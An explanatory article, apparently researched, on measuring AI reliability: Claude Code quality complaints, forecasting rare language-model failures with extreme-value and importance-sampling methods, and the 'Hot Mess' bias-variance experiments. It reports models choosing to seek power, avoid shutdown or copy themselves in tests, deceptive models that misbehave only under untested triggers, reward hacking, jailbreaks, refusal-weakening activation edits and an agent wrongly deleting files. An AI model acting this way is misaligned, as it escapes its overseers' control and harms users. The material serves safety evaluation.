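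Stella Laurenzo published a much more detailed audit of Claude Code, covering 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that she found Claude more often editing code without researching it first, and reasoning less deeply. These symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later found. But an analysis of more than 6,800 sessions, apparently hers, dated a 67% fall in reasoning depth to late February, before any of the three changes.

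Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, offered two explanations for the earlier fall. Since February, Claude Code had by default left Claude's reasoning out of the transcripts stored on users' machines, so an outside analyst could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. On February 9, Anthropic had also begun letting Claude decide how long to reason. The analysis also found that Claude now read about two files per edit instead of 6.6. The first explanation does not account for this, because file reads are not part of the hidden reasoning. Cherny also defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users, but Anthropic soon reversed that judgement.

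Users could not judge Anthropic's motives from bad answers alone, because a secret cutback and a routing bug can produce the same ones. In 2025 some users suspected that the company was deliberately reducing quality to cope with demand, which it denied, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Fortune (2026) reported that some users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response that year. Anthropic again said that it never intentionally degrades its models, although it had knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence when it reduced the default effort, a change it announced in the program.

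Outsiders can also detect a decline that did not happen. A tracker that tests an unchanged system once a week at the 5% level will raise two or three false alarms a year on average. In early 2026, qwesr123 pointed to a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month on one such tracker, in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*. It is unclear whether that was a real fault, and Anthropic's postmortem covers nothing before March 4.

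A claim that spread widely in April 2026 had much weaker evidence. BridgeMind, which runs a coding benchmark, announced that Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", or secretly weakened, because its accuracy on a hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft objected that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the scores were 87.6% and 85.4%, and most of that difference came from a single fabricated answer.

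Even if the 30 tasks had been no harder than the original six, the result would have been weak. With pass-or-fail scoring, the standard error of the difference between two tests this small is about 17 points, more than the 15-point fall. Claude Code users had good reason to complain that spring, but BridgeMind's retest was not evidence of the problems they faced. By the time Okoth reported it on April 13, Anthropic had restored the higher effort setting and fixed the reasoning bug.

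## Estimating the chance of failures too rare to observe in testing

A failure can fairly be called bad luck only if someone estimated its probability before it happened. A company can run a few thousand more problems to detect a 3-point drop in quality, but that is too few to measure a failure that occurs once in a million queries. By the rule of three, a test of 3,000 queries without a failure shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At that rate, a system that answers a billion queries a day would fail a million times daily. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a system's safety training, that looks useless after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million in the real world.

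Some failures are rare because few people send the query that causes them. Others are rare because the system almost always samples a safe answer to a common query. Researchers have estimated the risk from rare queries by extrapolating from the queries they tested. To estimate the risk from rare answers, they have made harmful answers more frequent and then adjusted the estimate for the increase.

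### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test treats two queries alike if neither produces a failure, even though one may have been much more likely to. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. In most of their experiments, they chose a specific harmful answer and calculated the probability that the system would write it, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will probably pass a hundred tries, although it can still produce the behaviour.

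Elicitation probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude, so Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A probability of one in a million scores −2.63, 1% scores −1.53 and 50% scores 0.37. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line

ln S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. In a test of *M* queries, the usual estimate of that share for the *i*-th highest score is *i*/(*M* + 1). Extending the line gives the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, which is −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. This is the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

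Suppose a test has 999 queries, and the ten highest scores are −2.00, −2.25, −2.30, −2.42, −2.50, −2.53, −2.60, −2.62, −2.66 and −2.70. The worst query has an elicitation probability of about one in 1,600, and the tenth about one in 2.9 million. A least-squares fit gives *a* = −3.33 and *b* = −13.59. For 100,000 queries, ln *n* is 11.51, so the forecast score is −0.62, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 15%.

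| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the worst query | Forecast elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.42 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.86 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.93 | 39% |

The straight line amounts to a power law, so every tenfold increase in queries halves −ln *p*. Averaging the elicitation probability along the whole line gives about 1.2 failures per 100,000 queries. Over 95% of that risk comes from queries worse than the one-in-1,000 query that a test of this size can be expected to include.

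Jones and colleagues tried this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries about each and measured how readily four language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, would give away a key fact about it. They fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

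Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. As with Goldman's 25-sigma losses, ordinary cases predicted the *tail* poorly, meaning the rarest and most extreme values in a distribution. The gap was wider for forecasts of how often queries would exceed an elicitation probability that almost none had reached in the test. The line was off by a factor of about six on average, and the bell curve by a factor of about 4,500. For the chance of at least one failure across all queries, the line was off by a factor of about 20.

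In another experiment, the researchers varied the system prompt instead of the query. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no test prompt made the bad option more than 50% likely, forecasts of its highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5. The researchers also sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of calculating the probability of one fixed answer. When the worst query in the test had a failure probability below 50% but the worst in the larger set was above 50%, they correctly forecast this 75% of the time.

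The simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, because the researchers had to measure them to check the forecasts. A company that tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to extend the line over six orders of magnitude, with no measurements to check the forecast against.

### Why the tail might follow a line

The method borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many draws. Its central theorem is that the maximum of *n* independent draws, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three kinds of distribution as *n* grows. The Gumbel distribution arises from tails that thin out faster than any power law, such as the bell curve's. The Fréchet distribution arises from power-law tails, such as those of Student's *t*, and the Weibull distribution from quantities with a fixed upper limit.

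A companion result describes everything above a high threshold instead of only the maximum. Of the draws that exceed the threshold, the share that exceed it by more than *x* is approximately

(1 + ξ*x*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the *generalised Pareto* tail, where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power law, a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at some maximum, and as ξ approaches zero the formula becomes e^(−*x*/σ), whose logarithm is a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that ξ is zero, which is why they call theirs the *Gumbel-tail method*. They argue by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's average error falls in a roughly straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar line. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not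 prove it.

The forecast depends heavily on ξ. In the worked example, σ is 0.30 and the threshold is the score that one query in 100 exceeds. The forecast for 100,000 queries is 15% with ξ at zero, but it would be 84% if ξ were 0.2 and 0.8% if ξ were −0.2. Ten scores are too few to tell which value of ξ is right, because an estimate of ξ from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3.

### What breaks the forecast

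In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out where the forecast's errors come from. One source is the small number of points. If the worst query in the example had scored −2.25, the same as the second-worst, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 7% instead of 15%. With only ten points and the usual *i*/(*M* + 1) shares, the line also tends to overestimate the risk, which may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated it in only about a third of cases.

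The tail may also curve away from the line. The forecast is then too low if the tail is heavier than the line and too high if it is lighter. A larger test reduces this error for some kinds of tail, but not for a power law.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test is missing a kind of query that causes the failure. Suppose one query in 50,000 belongs to a type that always causes it. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of that type, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about two. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. Those scores may fall on a perfectly straight line, but the line can't predict failures from the rare type.

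This seems to happen with real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic-labeled prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues had generated all their queries about a substance from a single instruction, which probably made the queries more alike than those of real users and the probabilities easier to forecast.

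A change in the user population has a similar effect. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to mild attempts to extract a password and then deployed the system against other kinds of attempt, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes and note that attackers may adapt their queries to the system.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the system until the forecast fits it. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. Without a safeguard, however, the training improved the forecast partly by making the system worse, and the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A company that uses this method therefore has to measure both the accuracy of the forecast and the safety of the system.

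### Making rare answers common

Extrapolation starts from elicitation probabilities, which may be too small to measure by ordinary sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained language models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most probable reply, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each.

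Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 100 failures, and so about 10 million replies. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by drawing replies from an altered version of the system that fails often. Each harmful reply *x* then counts only in proportion to how probable it was under the original system. If *p*(*x*) is that probability and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the altered version, the estimate from *k* replies is

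(1/*k*) × sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the harmful replies

For example, the altered version may write 50 harmful replies out of 500, each 1,000 times as likely under the altered version as under the original. The original's estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the original would probably have found no failures.

Angell and colleagues create the altered version by adding a pattern to the system's internal activity, which weakens its tendency to refuse. They can also switch back to the original system after the first few words of the reply, so that the estimate needs correcting only for those words. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

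The altered version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If half of the original's failures are replies that the altered version almost never writes, most estimates will be about half the true figure. Very occasionally, one of those replies will appear with an enormous weight and make the estimate far too high. The average over many estimates is correct, but an engineer usually has only one. Engineers can check whether a few replies dominate the estimate by calculating the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If one of 50 harmful replies has 90% of the total weight, the effective sample size is 1.2. This check can't detect failures that never appeared in the sample.

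Long replies make the problem worse because the weights multiply from word to word. If the two versions differ by 10% on each of 100 words, always in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of about 14,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered version to produce the failure while penalising large differences from the original. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For their most easily checked events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Those events were simple and verifiable, such as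 whether particular words appeared, and the larger of the two models tested had about 2.6 billion parameters. The tests don't show how well the method works for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also used an unsafe version, but without weights. They blended the word scores of the language model Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that had lost its tendency to refuse. They measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests, then extended the trend to estimate the rate for the original. The method separated prompts that sometimes fail from those that never failed in 100,000 runs as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs. The comparison did not measure how accurate the method's probabilities were. The method relies on another straight-line trend that the researchers observed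 but did not derive.

These methods also have practical drawbacks. Importance sampling normally requires control over the system's internals, which outside reviewers rarely have. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. Another language model usually classifies the replies as harmful or safe, and if it wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, it will roughly double the estimated failure rate when the true rate is one in 10,000.

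Even an accurate estimate covers only one wording of a query. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase each harmful question 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question, the chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion in the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 in the worst rephrasing. They therefore combined estimates for many queries. If a share F of tested queries have a risk no higher than some limit, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^*n*. If F is 99.9%, that chance is 63% for 1,000 queries. Estimates from 30% of the rephrased questions predicted the worst risk in the other 70% well. But a random split will usually put rephrasings of the same question in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for entirely new questions.

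### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

A one-in-a-billion failure can be broken into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. *Multilevel splitting* does this by setting a series of levels on the way to the failure. It runs many samples, discards those that fall below the first level, copies the survivors, varies the copies at random and repeats the process at the next level. The estimated probability of failure is the product of the fractions that survive at each level. With 1,000 samples at each of nine levels, and ideal mixing, the relative error would be about 28%. Ordinary sampling would need around 12 billion runs to match that error.

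The hard part is finding a measure of progress towards the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a case where one exists. It estimates how often a random input would make a given word the system's top choice for the next word, so progress can be measured by how far that word's score falls below the highest score. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and came from about 4.3 billion runs on each kind of input. Parulekar and Liu worked with the system's internal activity instead of text, to make the copies easier to vary. Their estimates centred closer to the truth than those of rival methods, but were more scattered than those of the strongest rival. They also depended on a statistical description of the internal activity that was sometimes wrong for extreme values, and the largest systems tested had only four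 layers.

A *weighted ensemble* applies a similar idea while a reply is being written, without altering the system. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many replies at once, with equal weights that add up to one. At intervals they group the unfinished replies by how likely each seems to end in failure. They copy replies in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drop some from crowded groups, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, two replies with a weight of 0.01 each might become ten with a weight of 0.002 each. The estimated chance of failure is the total weight of the replies that fail. This estimate is correct on average however the replies are grouped, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

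One test estimated the probability of a toxic continuation of a children's story, which was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ based on about a million ordinary samples. With 14,336 samples per estimate, one version of the method averaged 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 attempts. The close match is partly luck, because the million samples contained only about 13 toxic stories, which gives a Poisson interval of 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the true rate. Single estimates also had a standard deviation of 2.07 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability being estimated. The best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and grouping the replies by their current toxicity alone was less efficient than not grouping them.

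Samples from a weighted ensemble remain useful if the definition of a failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, their best estimates stayed within about 3% of the reference. Estimates from methods that had concentrated on the original failure were up to about 60% too low. Investigators often classify an incident only after seeing it, so a company that has kept weighted-ensemble samples can estimate the rate of the new class of failure without starting again.

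Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated a whole distribution instead of the probability of one event. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, let a small language model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the change in a way that favoured extreme results. By combining samples with different degrees of this bias, they could estimate how often the model would write extremely hard-to-read text. Each distribution took more than 400 million words or pieces of words. The tail estimates sometimes changed by nearly their own size when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so they are reliable only to within an order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues found that Dorman's approach produced no failures for events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

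### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

Suppose the true probability is one in a million. Is an estimate of one in 10 million better or worse than one in 100,000? Both are wrong by a factor of ten, but the low estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous system, while the high one could lead it to spend money on a harmless fault. Parulekar and Liu argue that a score should make this choice explicit. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, their penalty is

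*q*^(α − 2) × ∫ (*t* − *q*) / (*t* + ε)^α d*t*, with *t* running from *q* to *p*

The number α controls which direction of error costs more. With the small constant ε set to zero, the penalties are as follows.

| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito loss) | 6.7 | 1.4 |

Squared error gives almost no penalty for a low estimate, and a penalty of only 0.5 for an estimate of zero. Without the constant ε, an estimate of zero would have an infinite penalty when α is 1.5 or 2, making it impossible to compare methods that sometimes find no failures. But ε also determines how large the penalty is, so the ranking of these methods can depend on it. With ε at 10⁻¹² and α at 1.5, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event has a penalty of about 2,000, as much as hundreds of tenfold errors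 combined. The penalty is *proper*, which means that a forecaster unsure whether an event will happen gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Which method performed better depended on α. With α at 1.5, multilevel splitting outperformed the strongest alternative on two of three systems and roughly tied with it on the third. With α at 2, the alternative performed better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that cautious safety auditors may prefer the method that overestimates.

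Overestimating the failure rate is reasonable before a release, but it can lead a company to misjudge an incident afterward. If the estimate is ten times too high, the true failure rate can rise tenfold without exceeding it, and the company may attribute the extra failures to bad luck. It would be better to use an unbiased estimate for judging incidents and add a separate safety margin when deciding whether to release the system.

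### Judging a failure against the forecast

Suppose a reviewer wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a correct forecast and at least an 80% chance of rejecting a wrong one. If failures are independent, the Poisson formula gives the smallest number of failures that meets both conditions. The last column gives the exposure for the test, as the number of failures the forecast predicts.

| True rate compared with the forecast | Failures needed to reject it | Failures the forecast predicts |
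|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 times | 2 | 0.35 |
| 5 times | 4 | 1.36 |
| 3 times | 7 | 3.28 |
| Twice | 15 | 9.24 |

Two failures in the first 350,000 queries are enough to reject a forecast of one failure per million. Detecting a rate only twice the forecast takes 15 failures in about 9.2 million queries. If one faulty update caused all 15, they count as little more than a single failure.

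These numbers are correct only if the forecast is exact, but forecasts of this kind have large errors. Jones and colleagues' frequency forecasts missed by a factor of about six on average, so it is safer to treat a forecast of one in a million as a range that extends to about one in 150,000. Three failures in 500,000 queries would be surprising at one in a million, where the probability of three or more is 1.4%, but ordinary at one in 150,000. Rejecting the whole range at the 5% level would take eight failures. If a company publishes only the central figure, its forecast therefore looks easier to refute than it is, but a very wide range is almost impossible to refute.

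A failure within the forecast range also doesn't show that the system is as reliable as forecast. Exactly one failure in 500,000 queries has a probability of 30% at the forecast rate of one in a million, and 21% if the true rate is five times as high. The likelihood ratio is about 0.7, so the failure barely changes the odds between the two rates.

Engineers can learn more from a single failure by measuring the elicitation probability of the query that caused it. In the worked example, suppose the system fails once in its first 10,000 queries. The forecast gave that about an 11% chance, so the failure alone is no reason to reject the forecast. The engineers then send the same query 1,000 more times, and the system fails 600 times. According to the fitted line, only about one query in 7.5 million should be that dangerous, and the chance of meeting one among 10,000 is about 0.13%. A much better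 explanation would be that the test left out a type of query. If the system had failed only 20 times out of 1,000, the query would have been about as dangerous as the forecast predicted for the worst of 10,000.

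## Separating consistent errors from scattered ones: the "Hot Mess" experiments

Engineers who rerun a failed query can check both how often the system fails and whether it fails in the same way each time. If it repeats one wrong answer, it has probably learned something false or is pursuing the wrong goal, but if it gives a different wrong answer on every run, it may have no settled answer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how AI systems' errors divide between these two patterns in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

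Their method rests on an identity that statisticians have long used:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is the spread of its individual answers around that average. Statisticians usually apply the identity to a model that they retrain many times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each trained system fixed and ran it repeatedly on the same task. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

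error-incoherence = variance summed over all questions / error summed over all questions

At 0, every error repeats exactly. At 1, the system's average answer is right and every error is a departure from it.

### Two systems with the same error rate

Suppose two systems each answer the same four-option question ten times. The right answer is A, and each system chooses it once. The first system chooses B the other nine times, while the second chooses B, C and D three times each.

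We can write an answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. A wrong answer differs from the right one by 1 in two places, so the squared distance between them is 2. Both systems are wrong nine times in ten, so their average squared error is 1.8.

The first system's average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0). Its squared bias, which is the squared distance from that average to the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. This leaves a variance of 0.18. The second system's average answer is (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), so its squared bias is 0.9² + 3 × 0.3² = 1.08.

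| System | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats B | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Scatters over B, C and D | 1.8 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 40% |

This version uses the Brier score, a standard measure of squared error. For most of their multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used a version based on the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which gives the two systems scores of 11% and 73%. They found similar trends with both versions, but a figure such as 40% is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

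The result also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the answers. If they record only "right" or "wrong", the two systems look identical, each with an error-incoherence of 10%.

### How the researchers measured bias

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. They normally ran each task at least 30 times. The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They ran each of these questions three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes the effect of changing the prompt. They also asked the models how they would behave in safety-related situations, such as being shut down, and used the answer labelled as safe as the target.

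The coding agents worked on 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each run recorded which tests the agent's code passed, and the target was to pass every test. If the code passes a test in a fraction *q* of runs, the error is 1 − *q*, the squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*). The error-incoherence for a single test is therefore *q*, the pass rate. Two different bugs that make the same test fail count as the same error.

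The researchers also trained small language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Bias was the distance from the average end point to the true minimum, and variance was the scatter of the end points. The models always chose the most probable next symbol, so repeating a run from the same starting point would have given the same result. The scatter came from using 4,096 different starting points, unlike the variance of a chatbot that changes its answer when asked the same question again.

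### Longer runs and harder questions

The most consistent result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a run. Hägele and colleagues found this across all the tasks and leading systems they measured when they sorted questions by how long the systems reasoned about them. On the coding tasks, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. Of the coding agents, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence at the start and the fastest increase.

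Systems reason longer about harder questions, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The researchers therefore split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered.

Even this does not show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. A system that is undecided on a given run may reason for longer and also settle on an unusual answer. When the researchers gave systems a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every system except Sonnet 4. If length were the main cause, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence.

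Averaging several runs reduced the scatter much more reliably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while bias stayed the same. For the scattering system in the worked example, averaging eight runs would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and the total error from 1.8 to 1.17. But the error could never fall below the bias of 1.08, and A would still be the least popular of the four options.

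Averaging is much more useful when the system is usually right. If a system answers a question correctly in eight runs out of nine, a majority vote over nine runs is wrong only about once in 700 votes. If it gives the same wrong answer in eight runs out of nine, the vote is wrong almost every time. Agents often cannot use voting, because an action in one run, such as sending an email, may be impossible to undo.

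### Whether larger systems are messier

The results for size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their error-incoherence stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers call noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 did not show the rise on hard questions. Among the imitation optimisers, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew. The researchers also cite a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI systems, organisms, people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but these rankings reflect people's impressions.

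Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues reanalysed the raw data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) and found that the formula alone can make error-incoherence rise with model size. In the logarithmic version, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the system's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. A system that is right in eight runs out of nine scores 100%, because its one wrong answer is also the only one that differs from its most common answer. If a system instead gives the same wrong answer in eight runs and the right answer in the ninth, it scores 12.5%, because only one answer differs and eight are wrong.

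Suppose a small system always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions out of 100 and answers the other 60 correctly in 80% of runs. It makes 52 errors per run on average, and 12 of them are departures from its usual answer. Its score is the share of errors that are departures, which is 23%. A larger system is always wrong on only five questions and answers the other 95 correctly in 90% of runs. It makes 14.5 errors on average, 9.5 of them departures, so its score is 66%. The score nearly triples even though the larger system changes its answers less often.

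This appears to have happened in the real data. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures, such as how often two runs on the same question disagree, to the hardest fifth of MMLU. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They also fell on GPQA.

These findings and the original ones can both be true, because a system can make fewer scattered errors even as those errors become a larger share of all its errors. Someone investigating a failure may want to know that share, since it indicates whether the failure is typical of the system. But the share is poor evidence that larger systems behave more erratically.

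Answers can also vary without anything being wrong with the model. Hägele and colleagues illustrate high variance with a question about being disconnected, on which Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every run. Graham and colleagues point out that a system may switch because the question is ambiguous or because the system has no preference. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations, asked each 20 times, and had another language model group the answers into incompatible positions. General-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4.

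The low figure for the general-purpose models is only moderately reassuring. A position that appears in 3% of answers has a 54% chance of not appearing in 20 runs. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions may favour these models, because developers often train models to give the answers that the researchers considered clear-cut.

### Industrial accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In their blog post, they imagine an AI system meant to run a nuclear power plant that gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They expect such failures partly because small deviations accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them.

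The researchers still regard wrong goals as a danger. Bias can arise because a system has learned its training objective imperfectly or because its makers chose the wrong objective. They worry that the second source will dominate as systems improve and the other errors shrink, so they recommend more research on badly chosen objectives and on *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well in training without doing what its makers wanted.

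*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". If a system has a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, nearly all of its error is variance, but the post adds that this is no reason to conclude the system won't pursue harmful goals. A co-author of the paper replied that this would still be a much better position, because any wrong goal would then differ between runs and over time.

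One author accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligent systems. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract in the conference listing still uses "incoherence". An author also apologised that the blog post was hastily written, but defended the paper's results.

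The post also accuses the researchers of assuming away deceptive systems, which behave well during testing. An author replied that deception would appear as bias, because the system would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. This is true only if the tests include cases where it does so. A system that behaves well in all 30 runs and misbehaves only under a trigger missing from the tests adds nothing to the measured bias or variance.

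A commenter on the post gave a better argument for the researchers' inference. A capable system with a settled wrong goal would usually have no reason to choose its actions at random, so scattered failures are evidence against that explanation. Another commenter replied that randomness is sometimes the best strategy, as in many games. The first commenter considered the evidence extremely weak anyway, which seems right for these experiments. Systems with and without a hidden goal would probably both make scattered errors on hard science questions, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

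### The choice of target

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that errors become more scattered on complex tasks but denies that organisations should therefore focus on preventing accidents rather than constraining wrong goals. Kinne's main reason is that the measure compares answers with a benchmark's answer key, which may not match reality.

The worked example shows how much error and error-incoherence depend on the answer key. If the correct answer were B instead of A, the system that repeats B would behave the same way and have the same variance, 0.18. But its error would fall from 1.8 to 0.2, and its error-incoherence would rise from 10% to 90%.

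Kinne is most concerned about *epistemic drift*, in which a system's answers stay consistent and pass the usual checks while gradually departing from the facts. An up-to-date answer key would reveal this drift as bias, so the problem is more with the key than with the decomposition. Hägele and colleagues list the need for well-defined targets as a limitation. Kinne, who founded a company that offers a method for detecting such drift, cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls that early may reflect poor testing before release rather than gradual drift.

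Even with the right target, variance does not identify the cause of a failure. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, another forum post, suggests that an agent may lose track of an early instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information and still choose badly. To tell these apart, it proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision, then giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would be of the third kind. The post predicts that lost instructions are the most common cause but reports no experiment. Engineers could make the same changes when replaying a real incident.

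### When a scattered failure is bad luck

High variance is a property of the system that its makers can measure before release. In the worked example, the scattering system's choice of C on any one run is due to chance, but the system is wrong 90% of the time, so its next wrong answer would not be bad luck. A failure is bad luck only if a correct risk model assigned a low probability to that class of failures, however much they differ from one another.

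Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file in one run out of 50, and it is a different file each time. Nobody could have predicted which file it would delete, and a second attempt would probably go well. But over 10,000 runs the agent will wrongly delete about 200 files. If its makers had claimed a rate of one in a million, their risk model was wrong, even though no failure repeated exactly. Even if they had correctly claimed 2%, the agent was still unfit for work on files that nobody had backed up.

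A consistent failure can also be rare. A driverless car might enter every closed lane it meets but seldom meet one. It would make the same mistake if run again in the same conditions, so averaging over runs would not help. For the agent that deletes files, a vote between several runs could lower the 2%, provided that each run only proposes deletions and the software carries them out only after the vote.

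## Claude's break-ins of 2026: rerunning an incident to see how often it recurs

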